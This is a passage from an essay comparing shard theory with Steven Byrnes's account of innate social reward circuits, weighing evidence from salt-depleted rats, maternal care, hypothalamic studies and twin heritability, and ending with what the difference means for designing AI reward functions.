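Suppose a girl has a concept of pleasure and has noticed that she smiles when she is pleased. One of her predictors has learned that when this concept is active, her innate pleasure signal is usually active too. This association is of little use when the pleasure is her own. But when her father smiles, his smile activates the concept, and the predictor forecasts pleasure even though he is the one feeling it.

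Two things could go wrong. If the girl has a stomach ache, she will have that feeling in mind instead of her father's good mood. And if she feels no pleasure herself when he smiles, the predictor should learn from its error and stop responding to other people's pleasure. Byrnes proposes that the flag briefly turns her attention away from her own body, so that the feelings she has in mind are those she associates with her father. The predictor learns only while she is attending to her own body, so it doesn't unlearn its response to his smile. All this takes a fraction of a second, so she can't easily notice it. Byrnes thinks the thought of her father only has to bring up the thought of a feeling, and she doesn't have to see things from his point of view.

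The brain also has to distinguish another person's feelings from one's own feelings about that person. Byrnes imagines working for Zoe, a tyrannical boss. One predictor uses what the employee sees and predicts stress whenever Zoe approaches, because talking to her is stressful. A second uses the employee's concepts of feelings and predicts stress only if Zoe herself seems stressed. The genome would have to set up both, with different inputs and different conditions for learning.

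One reader doubted that the thought "she's happy" overlaps enough with being happy for this to work, and thought innate detectors for facial expressions were more likely. Byrnes replied that the two only have to overlap partly, as thinking of yourself juggling does with thinking of someone else juggling. He added that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, so a reaction to faces can't be the main explanation. That is a good objection to an account based only on faces, but it wouldn't apply to one that included innate detectors for a cheerful or miserable voice.

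### Friends, enemies and stakes

Once the flag is on and the predictor has forecast a feeling, the innate circuit combines them with two further signals. One indicates whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. The other is a brief jump in bodily arousal on noticing the person, which Byrnes takes as a measure of how much is at stake. A simple formula for the result is:

reward = flag × stakes × friendship × feeling

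The flag is 1 when on and 0 when off. Friendship is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and the feeling is positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure. Suppose you notice that three people look unhappy, each with a feeling of −0.5. Your boss and your neighbour each have a friendship of 1, but the stakes are 0.8 for your boss and 0.2 for your neighbour. Your boss's unhappiness gives you a reward of −0.4, and your neighbour's gives you −0.1. The third person is a rival with a friendship of −1 and stakes of 0.8, so the rival's unhappiness gives you a reward of +0.4.

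Byrnes doesn't think the real relation is pure multiplication, since very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself. He also says little about how the brain identifies friends, which is a large gap because the friendship signal determines whether another person's pain feels bad or good to you. He suggests that someone who makes good things happen, for example by bringing you food when you are hungry, will gradually count as more of a friend, but he expects many other innate circuits to contribute.

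Some evidence suggests that other animals have a circuit like this. In a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, rats released other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards them. Byrnes accepts that a simpler mechanism could explain this, for instance if rats find another rat's happy squeak innately rewarding. He found no evidence on whether rats make an effort to spite rats they hate.

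### Four streams of reward

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four streams, based on whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want your friends to be happy | Approval Reward: you want your friends to like and admire you |
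| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want your enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with your enemies |

These are labels for groups of situations, and a single circuit produces all four. The circuit has no input that indicates whether the other person is thinking about you, so Byrnes explains the right-hand column by what tends to trigger it. It reacts strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or comes up and says "hey", and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. If Zoe seems pleased just then, the reward strengthens whatever led to Zoe being pleased with you. After enough of these moments, you want her approval as well as her happiness.

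Byrnes no longer thinks that the wish to be liked has its own innate drive. He also used to think that people want approval from those they admire, but now thinks that whose approval they want depends on how high the stakes feel. His nine-year-old craves his parents' admiration but didn't care that a four-year-old idolized him.

Byrnes has the impression that strong compassion and a strong wish for approval often don't occur in the same person, though we might expect them to if one circuit produces both. He suggests that someone who barely reacts to people in the corner of her eye, but reacts reliably to eye contact, will mostly have learned to want approval. Many autistic people may show the opposite pattern. If they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, most of what sets off the circuit will be people who aren't thinking about them, so they will learn compassion more than a wish for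 approval. This would reconcile the pattern with a single circuit, but Byrnes cites only everyday experience as evidence that the pattern exists.

### Objections to the circuit

A reader asked how the brainstem, which doesn't understand words, could tell that Zoe's "hey" is meant to get someone's attention, and that the someone is you. Byrnes answered that this has cause and effect backwards. People have innate reactions to sudden loud or nearby sounds, which evolved for noticing things like predators and prey, and Zoe has learned how to set them off. If "hey" doesn't work, she can say it louder, come closer, wave or poke you. Your name works because one of your predictors has learned to turn your attention towards it.

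So the circuit can't detect whether speech is addressed to you, and Byrnes's account doesn't require it to. If Zoe shouts "hey" at someone behind you, your circuit may react even though she isn't thinking about you. If such mistakes are fairly rare, they should have little effect on what you learn to want.

Another reader listed cases where the circuit seems to produce the wrong feeling, such as envy when a friend wins an award, admiration for a rival's courage, and compassion for an injured enemy soldier.

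Byrnes no longer thinks envy is a social instinct. A child who watches Sally drink juice is frustrated because she wants juice and can't have any, and would be just as frustrated if a shortage had left none in her lunch bag. But because Sally triggers the unpleasant feeling, she may start to seem like an enemy. To explain the rival and the soldier, he suggests that people switch between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two, depending on what they pay attention to. Someone who says that Genghis Khan's killings were catastrophic but that he was a talented leader may have switched halfway through the sentence.

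The same reader asked about guilt over something nobody will ever find out. Byrnes thinks people can firmly believe they won't be found out and still react a little as if they might be. He compares this to the anxiety of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside.

Each answer is plausible, but a friendship signal that can reverse within a second could fit almost any mixture of feelings. The reader couldn't tell whether the answers came from one consistent model or were just things that might work. Byrnes acknowledged the risk of making up explanations after the fact, and said that much of his reply was low-confidence brainstorming.

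Another objection was that the wish for approval doesn't explain why people began punishing others for breaking rules. If you want the approval of people who value honesty, you have an obvious reason to be honest. But punishing a liar will win their approval only if they already take punishment as a sign of what you value, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes agreed that this needed an explanation and suggested one in two steps. In the first, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and Alice gets angry because Beth is making her evening worse. In the second, everyone has learned from many such quarrels that people get angry at those who do things they dislike, so someone who wants to impress an honest friend can do so by getting angry at a liar. Only the first step relies directly on innate reactions. The second depends on what people have learned about one another,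 which fits Pope and Turner's theory.

### Altruism from smiles and large eyes

Pope and Turner's explanation of altruism needs much less innate machinery. In their example of the lost child at the fair, the only innate parts are a crude smile detector and an attraction to large eyes. Because smiles reliably go with a child's happiness and safety, the adult comes to care about that happiness and safety, and may then help a child without expecting to see a smile.

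In Byrnes's account, by contrast, a smile is a learned sign of pleasure, and the innate circuit responds to the forecast of pleasure. The two accounts therefore differ on a rival's smile, which should produce positive reward with a smile detector and negative reward with Byrnes's circuit. In CHAI's example of the friendship shard, Byrnes's circuit would normally give a larger reward for the friend's smile than for a stranger's, which a crude smile detector can't do.

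A smile detector also gives the adult no direct reward when a child is in trouble, because a frightened child isn't smiling. In Pope and Turner's account, the adult helps because past rewards have built a shard that favours plans in which children end up safe. In Byrnes's account, the child's fear also causes the adult an immediate penalty, which stops when the child is safe. Shard theory could easily add an innate dislike of the sound of crying, since the input would come straight from the ears.

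### The nearby child and the distant child

Pope and Turner use their account to explain a puzzle from the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruined an expensive pair of shoes, but few give the price of the shoes to save a child far away.

Pope and Turner answer that people were mostly rewarded for helping children face to face, so seeing a child in danger activates the relevant shard more strongly than knowing about one. Knowing that some people are suffering somewhere activates it even less. They similarly argue that people don't offer a hundred times as much money to save a hundred times as many children because the rewards that built the shard came from helping one child at a time. On this view, evolution didn't have to build in a preference for people nearby.

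One reader thought this left too little room for understanding. The reader argued that if you see someone vandalize a friend's paintings, you will probably react strongly just because you understand what is happening. Pope and Turner can reply that the sight activates several shards at once, for the friend, the paintings and the work that went into them. Byrnes's account also allows for such a reaction, since its predictors respond to whatever the person understands about the scene.

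In Byrnes's account, the sight of the drowning child sets off the innate detectors directly, grabs the passer-by's attention and raises their arousal. Byrnes describes a news report about a distant earthquake as "several steps removed" from the signals that train the predictors. If the passer-by regards the child in the pond as a friend, the formula turns stakes of 0.9 and a feeling of −1 into a penalty of 0.9. For a child in a news report, with stakes of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.1. The formula also doesn't include the number of victims, so the penalty doesn't grow in proportion to it.

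But the child in the pond is a stranger. If strangers counted as neither friends nor enemies, their friendship value would be zero, and the formula would give no penalty however close the child was. Byrnes therefore has to assume either that people give an unknown child a positive friendship value from the start, or that some other innate reaction to children makes it positive. Pope and Turner don't have this problem, because their smile detector works the same way for everyone.

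In Byrnes's account, the wish for approval is a second reason to help the nearby child. He thinks people judge how much someone cares about others by how they act around a person who is suffering. Someone who never hears about Bob's troubles reveals almost nothing by failing to help him, but someone who chats with Bob and then walks away reveals a good deal. Byrnes uses this to explain why people who come across a problem and only partly solve it get blamed, while those who stay away don't. By the same reasoning, someone who walks past the pond can expect far more disapproval than someone who doesn't give to charity.

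People can also escape the penalty more easily by looking away. Byrnes accepts that his circuit encourages this, and mentions people who burn out from caring for others. A reward for smiles would encourage it less, because someone who looks away only misses a possible reward. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. His suggestions include the wish to be seen as compassionate, anxiety that holds their attention, and other drives such as love. Distance probably makes looking away much easier, since a reader can turn the page with less effort than a passer-by needs to ignore the pond.

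So both accounts predict that people will care more about the nearby child, and both explanations could be right. A passer-by might feel a strong penalty at the sight of the child and also have a strong habit of helping children face to face.

### Embarrassment, learned reinforcers and jealousy

Pope and Turner said they didn't understand how the brain works out the penalty for an embarrassing text message. Byrnes's circuit offers an answer. The next morning, the sender imagines her friend reading the message and wincing. The thought of her friend turns on the flag, and the wince brings displeasure to mind. Since she likes her friend and cares a lot about their opinion, she gets a large penalty, even if her friend hasn't read the message yet. Byrnes gives a pleasant example of the same thing, in which you realize that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment and immediately feel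 good.

Shard theory might explain the embarrassment without Byrnes's circuit if approval and disapproval are learned reinforcers, as money is. A child whose parents smile, hug her and give her treats when they are pleased might come to find their approval rewarding. A sign of disapproval might become unpleasant because it usually means she won't get any of these.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that learning of this kind would last. Suppose an innate circuit issues a penalty at the sight of a big spider. Someone who knows that a spider is nearby but can't see it may feel uneasy at first, because the situation resembles seeing one. But if the circuit issues no penalty while the spider is out of sight, she will gradually learn that an unseen spider is fine. She could then make herself feel better by closing her eyes. For the unease to last, the circuit must also issue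 a penalty when she thinks about the spider, which requires it to receive a learned forecast.

The argument works less well for approval than for spiders. Approval usually keeps bringing smiles, hugs and favours, which could stop it from fading as a learned reinforcer. A bigger problem for shard theory would be if people kept caring about the opinion of someone who never rewarded them in any other way. Wanting the approval of a famous person they will never meet again might be an example, although they could be generalizing from people they know.

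Byrnes's circuit doesn't explain romantic jealousy, which Pope and Turner's side couldn't explain either. If your partner laughs at someone else's joke, a person you love is feeling pleasure, so the formula gives you a large positive reward. Byrnes can say another circuit outweighs it, since he thinks love and lust have their own circuits. Or he could extend his explanation of envy. On that account, you badly want your partner's attention, you see it going to someone else, and frustration makes you see that person as an enemy. That would be quite close to the guess from shard theory's side that people learn jealousy from how unpleasant it is to end up alone.

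### What shard theory would have to give up

Byrnes's circuit is compatible with shard theory's central claim that people learn their values and that those values depend on context. He defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself, which is nearly how Pope and Turner explain the baby's wish for juice. The wish for approval depends even more on learning, because what wins approval depends on who is around. The genome doesn't need to specify the tastes that result. Byrnes thinks the wish can lead people to take up skateboarding, rigorous philosophy or halter tops, and that it leads thirteen-year-olds to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore the tastes of forty-year-olds.

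Turner's claim that the genome can't detect learned concepts holds only in its strict form. The flag is an imperfect sign that someone is thinking about a person, and the circuit can't respond to most of what someone might think or see. But if Byrnes is right, the genome makes rewards depend on thoughts about other people and on who those people are. Because the circuit rewards the thought of a happy friend, its effect would often be close to that of the innate reward for helping friends that Turner used to assume.

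To take in Byrnes's circuit, shard theory would have to drop the idea that innate reward responds only to simple patterns in the senses. In that circuit, the same smile can bring a reward from one person and a penalty from another, depending on what the observer has learned about them. The Team Shard overview's claim that innate circuits reinforce "blindly" would then be false for some of the most important human rewards. Pope and Turner would have less to revise than the overview, because they introduced the smile detector with a "perhaps" and Pope had already accepted Byrnes's predictors. None of their three assumptions about the brain would have to change.

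Whether shard theorists could still call the innate circuitry simple depends on what we count. The formula multiplies four numbers and would fit in one line of code. But the circuit also needs detectors for faces, voices and eye contact, separate predictors for your own feelings and other people's, control over attention, and rules for deciding who is a friend. This is far more than a sugar detector needs, but still very little compared with all that an adult wants from friends, rivals and colleagues.

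Once these parts exist, another social drive may need little more. Byrnes suggests that people also have a drive to be feared, which would use the same flag and a similar forecast of the other person's fear instead of their pleasure. As drawn, this circuit could wrongly reward you when a friend gives in to a bully who is threatening you both, so he would add a rule that turns it off while you are afraid. He thinks play, loneliness, love, lust and a general interest in other people have separate circuits too. So the total circuitry could still be large, even if each addition is small.

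In one respect, Byrnes has moved towards shard theory. He now derives the wish for approval from the compassion/spite circuit and no longer treats envy as a social instinct, so he explains more of social life with fewer innate drives. He finds it elegant that one circuit could produce so much, but says there could just as well have been two, three or seven circuits. If he is right that there is only one, evolution may have selected it because it made people help their friends, and the wish for approval may have started as a by-product. The wish for approval would then be an exaptation, as shard theory's side said human values tend to be.

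## Observations on which the two accounts may differ

Since shard theory could accommodate so much of Byrnes's circuit, few observations are likely to favor one account over the other. Shard theory also makes few definite predictions. When a reader asked for predictions that an experiment could falsify, one of the theory's authors replied that the best way to refute it is to disprove its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning. He thought it would be difficult to test the theory as a whole by experiment. A person's shards depend on everything that reward has strengthened in the past, so nearly any set of values could have come from some history of reward.

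Particular claims about innate reward are easier to test, and three views cover most of what the two sides have said. The sensory view is that innate reward circuits respond only to the senses and the state of the body. Apart from a few ready-made reactions, they influence decisions only by strengthening or weakening whatever came before. The learned-input view is that the circuits also receive learned forecasts, such as of a taste or of pain, and can reward a thought while the person is having it, but that the genome supplies only simple social rewards, such as one for smiles. Byrnes holds the third view, which adds circuits that use the forecasts for particular social purposes. Shard theorists could hold either of the first two views, though Pope's endorsement of Byrnes's predictors puts him closer to the learned-input view.

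### A lever that means salt

The best test so far comes from rats. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats with three metal levers. Whenever the first lever slid into the cage, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The second lever came with sugar water and the third with nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

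After at least fifty pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the signals of a severe sodium shortage, a state none of them had ever been in. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt. The first time it appeared that day, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, they had lost much of their interest in the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

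A simple multiplication gives this reversal. Suppose the lever predicts salt with a strength of 0.9, and the body's need for salt is −1 in a normal rat and +1 in a depleted one:

predicted salt × bodily need = 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 before the injection, and 0.9 × (+1) = +0.9 after it

The rat learned the 0.9 prediction of salt, which is the same on both days. Only the rat's need for salt changes, and the genome can specify a rule for that need because the body's sodium level is measurable. The sugar lever predicts no salt, so the change in need doesn't affect that lever's value.

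The real rule is probably not a plain product. Robinson and Berridge use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which adds the logarithm of a bodily factor to the learned value. In the normal state the factor is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a learned value of −2 stays at −2. If the logarithm rises to 4, the value becomes +2. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* mentions earlier work suggesting that the effects of taste and bodily state are simply added. All of these rules are short and can turn a bad cue into a good one without new learning.

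The sensory view can account for a reward for salt that depends on the state of the body. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level, but in sodium-depleted rats it produced larger peaks than those for sugar. On the sensory view, though, a rat has to taste the salt before the new reward can change its behaviour. Everything the rat had learned about the lever was bad, and no reward had ever built a shard for salt in the depleted state, so it should have kept away from the lever at first.

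On the other two views, an innate circuit can combine the forecast of salt with the body's need and immediately make the lever attractive. The experiment therefore bears on whether innate circuits evaluate a thought as it occurs, which is one of the questions that remain once the disputed words are removed. It doesn't distinguish the learned-input view from Byrnes's account, because the circuit that would explain the result has nothing to do with social life.

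Replying to a reader who had asked about the salt result and the behaviour of first-time mothers, one of shard theory's authors conceded that a version with only reinforcement and self-supervised learning "loses points" on both. He wrote that, unless he was missing something, both observations pointed to other mechanisms. The concession applies only to that version. Someone who accepts learned forecasts as inputs to innate circuits, as Pope does, can explain the salt result in the same way as Byrnes.

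### Could the rats have planned it?

A rival explanation is that the rats knew that the lever meant salt and that their bodies needed salt, and so went to the lever. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) discusses this possibility in detail. It distinguishes stored values, which an animal builds up from past rewards and penalties, from values that the animal calculates by using a model of the world to predict what will happen. Stored values can't explain the result, because the stored value of the salt lever was strongly negative.

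A planner does better, but it still needs a value for the salt it foresees. Dayan and Berridge compare planning to searching a tree whose leaves are possible outcomes, each with its own value. These rats remembered intense saltiness only as nasty, so their tree had no leaf from experience for "nice saltiness". If a rat had learned from experience which things are rewarding, it might have assumed that strong salt was still bad. Or it might have noticed that its body felt strange, become less certain, and explored more. In either case, it would have had no particular reason to choose the salt lever over the blank one.

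The value must therefore have come from something that the rat's experience with salt hadn't trained. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the state of the body and brain is a direct input to the calculation of value. Planning is then less of a rival explanation than it first appears, because even if the world model can predict salt, an innate rule is still needed to make the rat want it.

Approaching the lever wasn't a sensible way to get salt, because the lever wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced any. In some other experiments, rats needed to use what they knew about an action to get salt, and they failed to do so until they had tasted salt while depleted. Robinson and Berridge think the crucial difference is the presence of a distinctive cue that can itself become attractive. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes depleted rats that did respond more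 for salt without first tasting it in that state, but in at least one such experiment the lever was also a cue for salt.

These failures are awkward for Byrnes too. If innate circuits evaluate thoughts as they occur, a salt-depleted rat should also be attracted to the thought of an action that brings salt. Perhaps thinking of the action doesn't always bring the taste of salt to mind, so no forecast of salt reaches the circuit. Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) is about the apparent contradiction between the two kinds of result. It replaces *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, an earlier post that he now says contains "lots of mistakes and confusions".

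Twelve rats is a small sample, but the effect was large, and several earlier studies found the same general pattern. In those studies, salt-depleted rats drank a sour or bitter liquid that had once been mixed with salt, even though it no longer contained any and they had never tasted salt while depleted. Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. In depleted rats that saw the salt lever, Fos in the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons was more than 450% above normal. Dayan and Berridge report no significant rise there from depletion alone. This suggests that the region responds to the combination of cue and need, though it doesn't show which cells combine them.

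I would count the salt experiment as strong evidence against the sensory view.

 It says less about people, who rarely run so short of salt, and nothing about whether any innate circuit uses forecasts for social purposes.

### First-time mothers

The same reader pointed out that in many mammals, females without young avoid infants and may even kill them. Yet a female that has just given birth for the first time grooms and looks after her young straight away. The reader suggested that pregnancy hormones might make simple contact with the young very rewarding, and that the mother learns the rest of her behaviour from that reward.

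Hormones speed up the onset of maternal care in laboratory rats. A virgin female usually avoids pups at first, but she starts to retrieve them and crouch over them after living with a changing supply of pups for about a week. When experimenters give her blood from a rat that has just given birth, she starts within about a day. Damage to the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, disrupts this care. This area is also where Byrnes expects to find the cells that signal the presence or thought of another person.

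Researchers have narrowed the search further in mice, to a group of medial preoptic cells that make a chemical called galanin. Destroying these cells makes the animals worse parents. When researchers activate them in males that would normally attack pups, the males stop attacking and groom the pups more.

If hormones changed only what a mother finds rewarding, she would have to discover by trial and error which actions bring the reward, so we would expect her to start clumsily and improve. Practice does help, but many first-time mothers are competent too quickly for trial and error to be the whole explanation. This counts against a theory that relies only on reinforcement and prediction. A sensory view that includes some ready-made reactions to the smell, sound and touch of pups can explain their competence. The learned-input view and Byrnes's account can too, probably with the same reactions.

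Maternal care is poor evidence about learned inputs, because the mother can smell and hear her pups directly. It is much better evidence that evolution built some hypothalamic cells for a particular social function. Shard theorists can accept this, since they already accept innate nudges towards friendship. But a circuit that can switch an animal from attacking pups to caring for them is more specific than a general liking for large eyes.

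It's unclear how far this applies to people. Human care depends much less on giving birth, as fathers and adoptive parents show, and most people without children don't find babies repellent. The virgin rats are perhaps a better comparison, since they come to care for pups through contact, without the hormones of pregnancy.

### Cells for fighting and for company

Byrnes thinks rodent studies have clearly established that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can control innate social behaviour. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* he recommends a 2023 review by Mei and colleagues on the subject. Researchers have found that stimulating certain cells in the hypothalamus of a male mouse makes him attack a female, which he would normally court, or even an inflated glove.

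Byrnes also cites *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, by Liu and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2025. Liu and colleagues found two groups of cells in the preoptic hypothalamus of mice. One becomes active while a mouse is isolated and promotes the search for company. The other becomes active when the mouse rejoins its companions and reduces its need for company. This need seems to work a little like hunger, in that it grows with deprivation and contact satisfies it. The mice couldn't satisfy it without touch.

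That last detail fits the sensory view very well. The genome can connect touch receptors to a reward circuit without encoding anything about the mouse's companions. The need for company could then be a basic drive like hunger or thirst, and a mouse would learn where to find other mice through ordinary reinforcement. The learned-input view and Byrnes's account predict much the same behaviour. Byrnes can fairly add the circuit to his list of dedicated social drives, but this doesn't show that any circuit on the list takes learned forecasts as input.

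Experiments on hunger are a model for better evidence. Some hypothalamic cells are active in a hungry mouse and drive it to eat. They quieten within seconds when the mouse finds food, before it has swallowed any. After training, a signal that predicts food can quieten them too, so an innate circuit for a bodily need responds to something the animal has learned. If the isolation cells also quietened at a tone that had always come before a companion's return, the sensory view would be hard to defend for social needs as well.

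Experience also seems to change how hypothalamic cells respond to other mice. In male mice that have had little contact with others, the cells that respond to males overlap considerably with those that respond to females. The two patterns separate as the mice gain social and sexual experience. This fits the idea that learned signals reach the hypothalamus. But the connections inside the hypothalamus might also have changed with experience, which would make Byrnes's distinction between the parts of the brain that learn and the parts that don't less clear.

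Far less evidence of this kind comes from people. Byrnes quotes the neuroscientist Cornelius Gross, who said in 2018 that the literature on human behaviour leaves out the hypothalamus, partly because it is too small to image easily with ordinary brain scanners. Human and rodent hypothalami are broadly similar, which makes dedicated social circuits in people more likely but doesn't show that any of them works like the compassion circuit.

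### People who lack compassion

Byrnes's main human evidence is the difference between sociopaths and other people raised in the same society, which he explains largely by innate reward. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* he makes a similar argument about the wish to be liked or admired, which seems to be almost absent in some psychopaths. He says people vary in this wish as they vary in their sensitivity to pain or hunger, and that he would expect such variation in an innate drive. He would expect a useful learned strategy to be more uniform, like using fingernails to scratch an itch, which nearly everyone does.

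The comparison with fingernails isn't very convincing. Everyone scratches in the same way because everyone has itches and nails, and scratching works for all of them. Other learned behaviour varies enormously. Some people play chess for hours a day and others never play, yet nobody infers an innate drive for chess. Large differences in behaviour are compatible with innate differences, but they aren't strong evidence for them.

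Even if Byrnes is right that the cause is innate, all three views can explain it. On the sensory view, a child might get little reward from smiles and not mind the sound of crying, so the shards that make other people care about their friends would never grow. On the learned-input view, a child who feels little fear or pain would give the predictors of those feelings little to learn from, so their forecasts would be weak when someone else was afraid or in pain. In Byrnes's account, the predictors might work normally while the compassion circuit failed to respond to them.

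A difference in attention could have the same result. Someone who rarely notices other people's faces would have fewer chances to learn from them, even with typical reward circuits. Homes within one society also differ a great deal, so a person who grew up in an ordinary society may not have had an ordinary childhood.

Psychologists could separate some of these possibilities by testing each step. The most useful case for Byrnes would be a person who reacts normally to their own pain and fear, and who notices and accurately predicts what other people feel, but isn't moved by it. That would point to a fault in a step after the prediction. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether an innate circuit had failed or had worked normally in someone with an unusual history. Pope and Turner needn't deny that innate reward matters here, since in their theory society's feedback can't teach anything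 unless it triggers an innate reward.

### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wrote the critique of shard theory from behaviour genetics. He relies heavily on twin studies. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes probably explain part of the difference. A simple estimate is:

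heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose that identical twins correlate at 0.5 in their attitude to authority and fraternal twins at 0.3. The estimated heritability is twice the difference between these correlations, or 0.4. The home they share accounts for the remaining 0.1 of the identical twins' correlation. The other half of the variation comes from experiences they don't share and from measurement error. The estimate assumes, among other things, that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect the trait.

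Miller cites a 2015 review of 17,804 traits that drew on more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and the shared home usually made very little difference. The traits include physical ones such as metabolism, so this isn't an estimate for values alone. Miller gives a figure of about 0.4 for both political values and the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality. Animal behaviour is heritable too, with an average of 0.24 in a 2019 review of 476 estimates.

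Miller thinks these figures are inconsistent with a theory in which people inherit only a few crude rewards that everyone shares. But shard theory doesn't say that everyone has the same reward circuits, so this isn't a good objection to it. Pope wrote that the theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

Miller also objected that brain scans show genes influence the structure and wiring of the whole cortex. Byrnes answered by comparing the cortex to an artificial network for recognising images. The network's designers decide that layer 5 connects to layer 6 but not to layer 22, and that neighbouring pixels belong together, but the network still starts with random connection strengths and has to learn from scratch what cats look like. Both accounts already allow genes to set the large-scale layout of the cortex.

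Turner suggested that genes might also act through the settings of the learning process, such as how quickly a brain region learns or how its connections start out. Another commenter expected the balance between curiosity and other drives to vary, along with the age at which each region stops learning easily. Small differences in such settings could lead to large differences in what people come to care about.

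The learning formula from the disgust example shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a dog knocks over each of two children. Their predictors of pain start at zero, and the thought of a dog is the only active input. The first child's learning rate is 0.5 and the second's is 0.1. If their innate pain signals are both 1, the fall leaves them with fears of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If instead both have a learning rate of 0.5 but the second child's innate pain signal is only 0.2, the fears are again 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

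Identical twins would share the learning rate in one case and the strength of the pain signal in the other, so a twin study would find the fear of dogs heritable in both, although no gene has anything to do with dogs. Heritability therefore fits all three views, however high or low it is.

Both accounts have to explain the small effect of the shared home, because shard theory says values depend on what reward has strengthened, and Byrnes also derives desires from reward. Both sides can say that two children in one home have different friends and different accidents, and that people gradually find the activities that suit their innate rewards. Knowing where in the brain the relevant genes act would help more. If the genes behind differences in compassion acted mainly in the hypothalamus, that would favour differences in innate reward over differences in learning. But the answer may be unclear,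 because most traits depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and each gene tends to affect many traits.

### An experiment that could decide

Only the salt experiment and the similar behaviour of the hunger cells count clearly against the sensory view. Maternal care and the rodent circuits are evidence for innate social functions, but they don't show that the circuits use learned forecasts. The findings on psychopathy and heritability are consistent with every view. Nobody seems to have tested whether a circuit with a social function can change an animal's response to a learned cue before the animal has had any new experience.

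A maternal version of the salt experiment could do this. Virgin female rats would learn that one lever appears before a brief visit from pups, another before sugar water and a third before nothing. The visits would have to be short, since rats that live with pups start to care for them anyway. At the end of training, the rats should still avoid both the pups and the lever that precedes them.

The experimenters would then give the rats the hormones of late pregnancy and birth. Once the hormones had taken effect, the experimenters would present the pup lever in a clean cage, where the rats could not see, hear or smell any pups. They would also silence the medial preoptic cells that support parental care in half of the rats, but only during this test. The first appearance of the lever matters most, because the rats could start to learn after that.

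| View | Hormones, cells working | Hormones, cells silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory reward only | Rats still avoid the pup lever | Rats still avoid it |
| Learned inputs, but no dedicated parental circuit | Rats may approach it, through more general rewards such as warmth or touch | The same as with the cells working |
| Byrnes's account | Rats approach it on its first appearance | Rats approach it much less, or not at all |

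The other two levers would help rule out simpler explanations. If the hormones made the rats bolder or more active in general, the rats should also show more interest in the blank lever. If silencing the cells made the rats sluggish, they should lose interest in the sugar lever. The experimenters would also need a group without hormones, to check whether the rats' dislike of the pup lever had worn off on its own.

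A reversal in the virgin rats would be more informative than silencing the cells in an experienced mother. Even in Byrnes's account, the mother might keep approaching a pup lever out of habit, because her learned estimates of future reward would take time to adjust. Everything the virgin rats had learned would favour avoiding the lever, so habit couldn't explain a sudden approach.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. The lever might not bring pups to mind strongly enough, just as depleted rats sometimes fail to work for salt. The experimenters might also have silenced the wrong cells. Byrnes could reasonably ask for a few variations before giving up the idea, but repeated failures should eventually count against it.

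If the rats approached and silencing the cells stopped them, shard theorists could still accept a dedicated parental circuit that takes learned forecasts as input. They would then make the same prediction as Byrnes, and no further experiment of this kind could distinguish the two accounts. The result would still establish how the circuit works in rats.

Compassion between adults would need another test. Rats sometimes free a trapped companion, so experimenters could train them by playing one tone before a cagemate's release and another before the release of a rat they have fought. Under Byrnes's formula, the first tone should become attractive and the second unpleasant, even when neither rat is there. Silencing the hypothalamic cells responsible, which nobody has yet identified, should weaken both reactions without changing the rats' response to a tone that signals food.

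## What the difference means for designing AI reward functions

Pope, Turner and Byrnes study human values mainly to learn how to train AI. Roughly, shard theorists want to work out how to reward AI systems well, while Byrnes first wants to know exactly what rewards people.

### From people to AI

Human development is the only process Pope and Turner know of that reliably produces minds that care about things in the real world and, at least some of the time, about each other. It works millions of times a day despite differences in genes, culture and experience. They think it runs on simple rewards, and that the genome can't locate a person's concept of a friend in the brain. If they are right, AI developers may not have to locate that concept in a neural network either. Developers would still have to reward the right things at the right moments, but the network would form its own concepts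 and come to value some of the things those concepts stand for.

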